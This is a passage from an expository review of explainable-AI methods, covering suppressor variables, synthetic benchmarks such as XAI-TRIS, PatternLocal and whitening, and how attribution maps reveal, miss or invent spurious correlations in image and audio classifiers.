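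The high importance scores from networks that never saw a watermark in training may also partly reflect what those networks do. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 on balanced data and 0.85 on confounded data, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their outputs. The networks trained on balanced data are better evidence that the scores follow salience, because the watermark barely affected their performance yet still received far more than its share of importance. But even these networks may have used the watermark's pixels to filter it out of the picture underneath.

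Taking absolute values could also hide a difference between the networks. Four watermark pixels with scores of +1, +1, +1 and +1 push the output towards "dog", while scores of +1, −1, +1 and −1 cancel out, but the measure treats both cases alike. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient times input and integrated gradients responded to the weights through the signs of their scores, so the signed total over the watermark might have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones. The study had the data to check this directly, because the signed total should match the change in a network's output when the watermark is added to a photograph. The result still holds for the many people who look at maps that show only the strength of the scores.

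Given the methods chosen, the image was likely to have a strong effect on the maps. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP used a baseline of zeros, and LRP-ε is close to gradient times input, so all three tend to favour bright pixels. Sixt and colleagues had already found that deconvolution and LRP-αβ with the same weights lose information from the later layers. The study left out plain gradients and GradCAM, which passed the original randomisation tests, as well as LIME and methods that cover parts of the image. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings because ordinary users have no correct maps to tune them against. Their result is a serious warning about common defaults, but it does not show that every attribution method has this problem.

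The experiments also used only one type of network, a fairly small one with three convolutional layers, and didn't control how informative the animals were. A cat's face may have received at least as much importance as the watermark.

Within those limits, the study shows that LRP-αβ can highlight a bright watermark just as strongly in a network trained on images without watermarks. This weakens evidence such as an earlier result in which the method, with the same settings, highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark turned out to predict the class, which seemed to confirm that the map had shown what the model relied on. Clark and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that insert artificial lesions into medical scans. If the lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue, a method can score well by highlighting whatever is conspicuous, so they call for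 tests in which the informative features blend into the background.

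## Features that only cancel noise

The watermark was scored as important because it stood out in the picture. The laboratory temperature's score in the lung example was better justified because the model needed the temperature to correct the blood test, but the temperature is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and it causes problems for explanation methods even in a linear model with two inputs.

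### One signal and two readings

Stefan Haufe and others gave the standard example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores that many explanation methods give for it. The class $Z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model sees two readings:

$$X_1 = Z + H_1 \qquad\qquad X_2 = H_2$$

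$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normal noise with mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. The setup is like having one sensor that picks up a signal plus an electrical hum, and a second that picks up only the hum. Guessing the class from $X_2$ alone gives the right answer half the time.

With $X_1$ alone, the best rule is to predict from its sign. This rule is right unless the noise flips the sign, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.8}) \approx 0.87$.

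$X_2$ helps because it reveals most of $H_1$. The best linear estimate of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_1, H_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(H_2)} \, X_2 = \frac{0.8 \sqrt{0.8} \sqrt{0.5}}{0.5} \, X_2 \approx 1.01 \, X_2$$

Subtracting this from $X_1$ leaves $Z$ plus some leftover noise with variance $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$. Accuracy rises to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.288}) \approx 0.97$, and no other rule does better. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the model is

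$$f(x) = 0.70 \, x_1 - 0.71 \, x_2$$

The feature without any information about the class has the larger weight.

When $Z = -1$, $H_1 = 1.2$ and $H_2 = 1.1$, the readings are 0.2 and 1.1. The sign of $X_1$ alone gives +1, which is wrong. The model subtracts 1.11 from 0.2 and correctly outputs −1.

For this case the gradient is (0.70, −0.71). LIME fits a linear model to a model that is already linear, so with enough samples its coefficients are proportional to these two weights. SHAP with independent features multiplies each weight by the feature's value minus its average, which is 0 for both features, and gets 0.14 for $X_1$ and −0.78 for $X_2$. These add up to the output of −0.64. A reader of the SHAP scores would think $X_2$ was the whole reason for the answer and $X_1$ was evidence against it.

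This happens in ordinary medical cases. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that proposed the association requirement, describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. A reading of 140 is then 25 above normal at age 30 but only 5 above at age 70. A good model subtracts half the age from the reading, which gives age a negative weight. A doctor could easily conclude from this that old age protects against the disease.

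### Which methods credit the suppressor

The table applies Wilming and colleagues' formulas to the case with readings 0.2 and 1.1, but uses accuracy where they use squared error.

| Method | Result for $X_2$ | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | −0.71 | reports the model's weight |
| SHAP with independent features, integrated gradients from zero | −0.78 | multiplies the weight by the value |
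| SHAP that keeps correlations | −0.40 | averages the effect of learning $X_2$ first (0) and after $X_1$ (−0.80) |
| Deleting the feature | accuracy falls from 97% to 87% | sets $X_2$ to zero in every case |
| Permutation importance | accuracy falls from 97% to 81% | shuffles $X_2$ among the cases |
| Counterfactual explanation | lower $X_2$ by 0.46 and raise $X_1$ by 0.45 | finds the nearest input where the answer flips |
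| Pattern | 0 | takes the covariance of $X_2$ with the output |
| Marginal plot, FIRM | 0 | averages the outputs of real cases that share a value of $X_2$ |

(Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs for integrated gradients, but for a linear model the method's definition gives the weight times the distance from the baseline.)

Most methods that credit $X_2$ change it while holding $X_1$ fixed, or report the weight that describes such a change. The version of SHAP that keeps correlations does use the data, but it credits $X_2$ only when $X_2$ is added after $X_1$, because $X_2$ is informative only once $X_1$ is known. Permutation importance shuffles $X_2$, which lowers accuracy below the 87% that $X_1$ achieves alone, because the model then subtracts the hum of another case.

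The methods that give zero let $X_1$ vary with $X_2$, as it does in the data. When $X_2$ is higher by 1, $X_1$ is higher by 1.01 on average, and their contributions to the output, +0.71 and −0.71, cancel. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, reduces the marginal plot to a single number that measures how much the averages vary. The pattern method comes from the 2014 brain-imaging paper, which argues that a weight describes how to extract a signal from the readings, whereas the covariance shows where the signal appears. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others extended the idea to the neurons of deep networks in 2018 as PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

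Shapley values can also divide up the share of the outcome's variation that a model accounts for. Wilming and colleagues get zero for $X_2$ if they use the same model for every subset of features, but not if they fit a new model for each subset. Martin and Haufe warn that the zero holds only for this example and the shortcut of reusing one model.

Wilming and colleagues add that reading only the top-ranked features is no protection, since $X_2$ can have more than twice the weight of $X_1$. For example, if the second sensor records the same hum more quietly, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the weight of $X_2$ is 2.3 times that of $X_1$, while the accuracy stays at 97%. The warning applies to gradients, but less so to SHAP, because the values of $X_2$ shrink as its weight grows. Over many cases, SHAP scores for $X_2$ vary about half as much as those for $X_1$, whatever the units. In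 this example they can never vary more than those for $X_1$, since $X_2$ only has to cancel part of $X_1$. A ranking by typical SHAP score would therefore put the informative feature first, even though single cases like the one above reverse the order.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in a simulation that various methods failed to reject suppressors. It also states that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

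### Shapes on a blurred background

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) looked for the same problem in non-linear models. They generated sets of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it. In the moving task, the T or L appears anywhere, in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

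The background was independent noise in each pixel, blurred noise, or a photograph. Blurring creates suppressors, because a pixel next to the shape shares noise with the pixels under the shape. A network can use the neighbouring pixel to estimate that noise and subtract it. The accuracies suggest that networks did this. In the linear task, average accuracy was 88–90% with independent noise and almost exactly 100% with blurred noise, although the shape was fainter against the blurred noise.

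Clark and colleagues trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and required an accuracy of at least 80%. They then ran 16 explanation methods. Their measures included the share of importance that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to move the importance to turn the map into the shapes.

In most settings, explanations were worse with blurred noise than with independent noise. On the moving and XOR tasks with blurred noise, an edge detector that ignores the model did better than nearly all the methods. No method was best in every setting. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but they did worse when the shapes moved. One likely reason is that a covariance over the whole data set smears out a shape with no fixed position.

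The comparison between backgrounds is flawed because the shapes were not equally visible. Clark and colleagues adjusted the visibility in each setting until the models were accurate enough. In the multiplicative task, the shape's strength was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with blurred noise. Only the XOR task used the same strength, 0.1, for both. Fainter shapes might be harder to explain whether or not the noise is correlated.

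Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, removed this flaw. They kept the shapes in an XOR task at a constant strength and gradually replaced the independent noise with blurred noise. As the share of blurred noise grew, the explanations got worse for every method except the new one they proposed. This is better evidence that correlated noise itself makes explanations worse.

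### Removing the correlation first

Suppression requires correlated features, so one possible remedy is to decorrelate the data before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five such transformations on 8 × 8 versions of the images with blurred backgrounds. They chose transformations in which each new pixel corresponds to an old one, so the scores still form a picture. They trained new models on the transformed images and ran the same 16 methods.

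Averaged over methods and tasks, three closely related transformations brought the scores almost back to the level of independent noise. The two that helped least were Cholesky whitening, which goes through the pixels row by row and removes from each one what the earlier pixels predict, and partial regression, which removes from each pixel what all the others predict. The benefit also varied a good deal between explanation methods.

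The example with two readings gives nearly the opposite ranking, because partial regression is the only one of the five that brings the second weight to zero. It does so by replacing $X_1$ with $X_1 - 1.01 X_2$, which is already the cleaned signal. But the model's only important feature now contains $X_2$. The subtraction still takes place, but it happens before the model runs, so the scores can't show it.

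The other four transformations leave a non-zero weight on the second feature, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Cholesky whitening, for example, replaces $X_2$ with a multiple of $X_2 - 0.28 X_1$. This mixture contains some of the signal and has a correlation of −0.47 with the class. A score for the mixture is therefore justified, and it becomes false only when someone plots it at the position of the original $X_2$. Clark and colleagues point out that whitening has to mix signal and noise whenever there are more underlying sources than features, as in this example, which has three sources and two features.

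Whitening also requires a newly trained model. It can't correct the explanation of a model that a hospital or a bank already uses.

### Turning local weights into patterns

The method that Gjølbye and colleagues proposed, PatternLocal, leaves the model alone. It starts by fitting a linear model with weights $w$ near the input, as LIME does. Then it takes real cases from the training data, gives more weight to those close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde{y} = w \cdot x$:

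$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when few cases are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true class because scores based on the true class would explain the task rather than the model.

Their test case has two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a nuisance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best rule is the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_3$ only cancels the nuisance. At a point where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets twice the score of either real feature. The local linear model there is $-x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$, which equals $s_2 - s_1$. Since $d$ has dropped out, the model's covariance with $x_3$ is zero, and PatternLocal's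 scores are proportional to (−1, 1, 0).

Gjølbye and colleagues claim this result for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input. Their calculation, however, uses the covariances of the whole data set, and favouring nearby cases changes those covariances. Suppose that $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are normal with variance 1, and that the weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation $h$. In the case above, the score of $x_3$ relative to either real feature is then

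$$\frac{2}{1 + h^2}$$

This is 0.2 for $h = 3$ and 1 for $h = 1$, and it approaches the gradient's value of 2 as the neighbourhood shrinks. A user therefore has to trade off removing the suppressor, which requires a wide neighbourhood, against capturing what is special about the case, which requires a narrow one.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal did better than the other methods on the XOR and moving tasks, except on the moving task with blurred noise, where edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on separate images by comparing its maps with the correct answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and guided backpropagation had none. People with real data have no correct answer to tune against, so they should expect worse results.

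The results on brain scans are more mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues used 7,500 scan slices with artificial lesions and a convolutional network that classified the lesions as round or irregular with over 90% accuracy. For LIME and PatternLocal, they grouped the pixels into patches. In the table, distance is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the longest distance in the image. Lower numbers are better in every column. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where 1 is the strongest possible score.

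| Method | Distance, all scores | Importance outside lesions, all scores | Distance, strongest scores | Importance outside lesions, strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

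When all scores were included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than every other method tested, including edge detectors. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that testing only the strongest scores is more realistic, because people often look only at the most important patches. PatternLocal had the shortest distance on that test. Integrated gradients still put more of its importance on the lesions than PatternLocal did on average, though its results varied enormously from image to image. These results support a clear improvement over LIME for the strongest patches, but not the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

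The method also needs training data that resemble the case, with the same things in the same places. Brain scans are usually aligned this way, but holiday photographs aren't.

### Is a score for a suppressor false?

The score of −0.78 for $X_2$ is defensible if an explanation should be faithful to the model. Setting $X_2$ to its average of 0 in the example changes the output from −0.64 to 0.14 and flips the answer from −1 to +1. The score is the first output minus the second. An explanation that gave $X_2$ a score of 0 would not explain the answer of −1, because the other reading, 0.2, points towards +1.

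A stronger defence is that $X_2$ is decisive in this case, even though it carries no information about the class by itself. The probability that the class is +1 is 62% given $X_1 = 0.2$ alone, but 0.2% given both readings.

Haufe and colleagues reply that people want the scores for purposes this defence doesn't cover. A scientist who searches for variables linked to a disease would put age on her list, and a follow-up study of age and the disease would find nothing. A person who uses the counterfactual explanation to try to change the outcome would lower $X_2$ by 0.46 and change $X_1$ as well. But if the hum reaches both sensors, turning it down far enough to lower $X_2$ by 0.46 also lowers $X_1$ by about 0.46, so the output and the class stay the same.

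They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The example model's output is statistically independent of $X_2$ because the subtraction removes it completely.

Both sides can accept every number in the example, since they disagree only about the sentence that goes with it. The −0.78 is true of what happens when $X_2$ changes and $X_1$ doesn't. It is false as a claim that $X_2$ goes with the class, or that changing $X_2$ in the world would help. Most people who see a bar chart of importance scores probably have one of the false readings in mind, so the critics have the stronger case about ordinary use. (Haufe is a co-author of all the studies of suppressors described above, and they share his group's definition of a correct explanation, so tests by other groups would be useful.)

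An easy precaution is to print each feature's correlation with the target next to its score. $X_2$ would have a score of −0.78 and a correlation of 0, so the reader could see that it matters only in combination with another feature, but not why.

### Two bits that matter only together

Let the two fair coins from the earlier example be bits $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, with a target $Y$ that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit is associated with $Y$ by itself. Martin and Haufe argue that judging features one at a time is insufficient, but their example, the product of two fair bits, doesn't show this because $A$ is associated with the product by itself. The product is never 1 when $A$ is 0 and is 1 half the time when $A$ is 1.

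A model that computes $Y$ perfectly gets these scores at $A = 1$, $B = 0$:

| Method | Score for $A$ | Score for $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 | 0 |

SHAP starts from the average prediction of 0.5. Learning one bit leaves the prediction at 0.5, and learning the second raises it to 1. Each bit comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase. The methods that correctly rejected the suppressor also reject both bits, which are the only features in this example.

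The XOR task in *XAI-TRIS* has the same structure. Each shape is bright as often as it is dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as the correct answer, because they allow for features linked to the class by construction. A strict test of one pixel at a time would mark every pixel highlighted by a perfect map as false. PatternLocal avoids this problem in its test case, also a kind of XOR, because it takes covariances with a linear model fitted near one input rather than with the output of the full model.

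No refinement of this sort can settle every case. Suppose someone encrypts a one-bit message with a random key, so that the encrypted bit is 1 if the message and the key differ. A model that sees the encrypted bit and the key can recover the message. The key is pure noise, independent of the message, and the model needs it only to cancel that noise in the encrypted bit. Now suppose a staircase lamp has two switches that people leave in random positions. The lamp is on if the switches are in different positions.

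The two data sets are identical, with the four combinations of inputs equally common and the target equal to 1 when the inputs differ. Models trained on them are the same function, so any explanation method that works only from the model and the data gives the inputs the same scores in both cases. Yet flipping either switch changes the lamp, while changing the key does not change a message that someone has already written.

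## Spurious correlations that explanations show, miss or invent

In a spurious correlation, a cue such as the hospital watermark in the lung example correlates with the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. This is nearly the reverse of the laboratory temperature, which helped a model even though it didn't correlate with the disease. A model that learns a spurious cue does well on test data from the same source and fails where the cue is missing.

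Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

People often use explanation methods to look for cues like this. There are four possible cases:

| | Explanation highlights the cue | Explanation doesn't highlight it |
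|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the cue | True explanation of a bad model | Missed shortcut (false negative attribution) |
| Model ignores the cue | Invented shortcut (false positive attribution) | True explanation |

An explanation map that highlights a hospital's watermark on a scan is correct if the model relies on the watermark. The map can look like a failure of the explanation method, but the flaw is in the model. Calling the watermark a spurious cue also requires knowing that it has nothing to do with lung disease, which no explanation method can provide.

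The famous demonstrations all belong in the top left cell. They show that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but they don't measure how often explanations miss or invent one.

### Snow and a source tag

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

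Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a machine-learning course, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

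Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, and nobody rated a sound classifier. We therefore can't tell from the study whether LIME would have made people suspicious of a sound classifier too.

Their experiment with newsgroup posts comes closer to a fair test. One classifier was trained on the original posts, and another on the posts with many of the words that don't generalise removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions and were good at picking the one that would work better on the websites. Nobody had told them which words were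 suspect, but a word like "Posting" is easy to recognise as irrelevant in a list.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They studied an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors and trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. When it recognised a horse, layer-wise relevance propagation often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. A neural network trained for the same task also did well, but its maps highlighted the horse and rider.

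The map alone would be weak evidence, since the cat and dog study of 2026 found that this method can highlight a watermark in networks trained on pictures without one. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also altered the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's decision became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These two results don't depend on the map, which was useful for showing the researchers what to cut out.

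### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs

Measuring how often explanations miss or invent a shortcut requires models known to rely on a cue and models known to ignore it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built both kinds in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They wanted to know whether explanations would reveal the problem to an engineer who doesn't know about the cue, for example when a network detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

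They used three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The cues were a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they took images without it that the network didn't assign to the chosen class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

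$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. This rule doesn't use any explanation method, so it provides an independent check on the explanations.

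They then compared attribution maps in four ways.

| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spurious network on an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue | The map shows the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network against normal network, both on images without the cue | A user who has no images with the cue gets no warning |
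| False alarm | Normal network against spurious network, both on images with the cue | The user can't tell the two networks apart |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal network on an image with the cue, against the ideal map | The map invents a shortcut |

The values are structural similarities, which equal 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Natural images compared with each other scored below 0.005.

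The next table shows detection and false alarms side by side for the tag. Each number measures how similar a map is to the ideal map, which highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands: spurious | Hands: normal | Knees: spurious | Knees: normal | Dogs: spurious | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
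| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But every value for the normal networks was also above 0.4, even though those networks ignored the tag. For the dogs, the gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal map than those of spurious networks. Guided backpropagation was the best at detection but also among the worst for false alarms, which is expected because it partly redraws its input.

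False alarms at this level matter because most models a person checks may be sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 models rely on a tag, and the map highlights the tag for 9 of those 10 and for 54 of the other 90. Then only 9 of the 63 models with a highlighted tag, or one in seven, rely on it. Even a method that rarely misses a shortcut is a poor guide if it also highlights the cue in most sound models.

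The figure of 0.4 can be misleading, though, because areas where both maps are blank count as a perfect match. The ideal map is blank except for a small tag, so an explanation that is also blank over half the image can reach a similarity of about 0.5 from that half alone. Comparing spurious and normal networks is more informative because both are scored against the same ideal map, and for the dogs there is almost no difference between them.

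Blur produced the opposite error. The networks relied on it just as strongly, but detection was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks, so anyone looking for the blur in these maps would probably have missed it.

I'm less convinced by the results on images without the cue. When the tag was the cue, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. That is weak or close to it on the paper's own scale, so those maps did differ. To interpret the difference, we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are when only their starting weights differ. If that similarity is also about 0.4, the difference is just noise from training, but if it is 0.8, the maps contain evidence that the network learned the cue.

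Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It struggled with blur even when they supplied blur as a concept. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV didn't distinguish a spurious network from a normal one. They considered a version that finds concepts automatically by segmenting images, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and didn't work for stripes or blur.

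Influence functions ranked more training images with the cue near the top when the network relied on that spurious cue. A user would see this only by choosing a test image that contains the cue, which again requires knowing what to look for. A common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class. This check was misleading, because networks that relied on the spurious cue scored better on it.

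### The experiment with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend for use) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
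|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People conclusively rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned that a spurious cue was possible and used TCAV. Attribution maps didn't persuade people even with the warning.

The explanations had some effect on people who had no warning. Their median rating of the spurious model was 3 with every method, compared with 4 without explanations, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, their median rating of the normal model stayed at 4, so they were somewhat more suspicious of the spurious model. The influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. These one-point differences deserve caution, however, because people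 who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

The study is a good guide to the methods of its time, covering four gradient-based maps, TCAV and influence functions on image classifiers that were then standard. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods can confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects. The user has to explain an image that contains the cue and, for the maps and TCAV, explain the class that the cue belongs to.

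### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations may contain more information than people can find in them. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue.

For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. The method's score is this classifier's accuracy, and 50% means the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations.

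The idea comes from information theory. If both kinds of network are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - \mathrm{JS}$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because real classifiers rarely get close to this limit. Unlike the measures of Adebayo and colleagues, the score means the same thing for maps, training examples and concepts, and it exposes a method that returns random noise.

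Integrated gradients and a method that ranks influential training examples did well. Their scores were highest for images of the class that had carried the cue in training, even when the cue was absent. Scores were lower when the cue was noise over the whole image than when it was a small square or stripe. Concept extraction did worst and worked well only when the cue was in the image.

An idealised example in the paper suggests how a map could reveal that a network relies on a cue, even when the cue is absent from the image. A network that has learned to associate hearts with a stripe might still attend to the place where the stripe would be, and the map would highlight an empty patch of background. A person would probably dismiss this patch as noise, but a classifier trained on thousands of maps could learn that it indicates reliance on the stripe.

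So these explanations can contain a warning, contrary to one reading of Adebayo and colleagues. But the reply doesn't give the engineer with the knee X-rays a usable tool. To train the second classifier, she would need many networks that rely on the hospital's tag and many that don't, and if she could build those, she would already know about the tag. The shapes are also much simpler than X-rays. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the information, and they call for new techniques that can use it.

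### Looking for cues nobody has planted

One such technique already existed. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which computes a map for every image in a class and sorts the maps into clusters. For the horse pictures it found four: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the source tag in upright and in wide pictures. (*Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates this analysis with current tools.)

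SpRAy also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues hadn't suspected. The neural network needed square pictures, so software had added padding along the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how the padding was made, the network's output changed strongly. Attribution maps can therefore help reveal cues that nobody suspected, though a person still had to look at the clusters and work out what they meant.

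Researchers have also found shortcuts in models that learn without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that all the models it examined for flagging unusual images made some decisions for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used techniques based on layer-wise relevance propagation and concludes that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. Other systems are often built on unsupervised models and can inherit their shortcuts. The anomaly study measured the effect by comparing its explanation maps with annotations of where the real anomaly was, but when the two disagree, either the model or the map could be at fault. Combining several of the models, a fix aimed at the shortcuts, also improved the results, which gives more reason to think the shortcuts are real.

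Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested whether findings like these help to repair a model. They deliberately made the conditions hard, with little training data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation data. They compared five ways of correcting an image classifier, three of which use explanation techniques, and those three generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images that would flip the model's decision and adds them to the training data. (Bender proposed that method, so a comparison by another group would be worth having.)

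Most of the methods need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran these methods twice, once with true labels for the cue and once with labels from SpRAy, and found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance. The difficulty with imbalance is understandable, because a stronger spurious correlation leaves fewer cases that could reveal it. If only 5 of 500 dog photographs lack the cue, SpRAy has only 5 maps from which to form a second cluster.

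Newer tools are meant to automate the interpretation of the clusters. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that first masks short segments of a recording and measures the effect on the classifier's output, to find the moments that matter most. It keeps the top 10% and uses six audio-language models to describe them. Another language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and keeps those that at least three of the six models produced.

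They tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings that contained the cue and another on recordings without it. They counted a shortcut as learned only if the first classifier did significantly worse when the cue was missing. Each recall figure is the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds.

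| Target sound | Cue | Recall with the cue | Recall without it | Description of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

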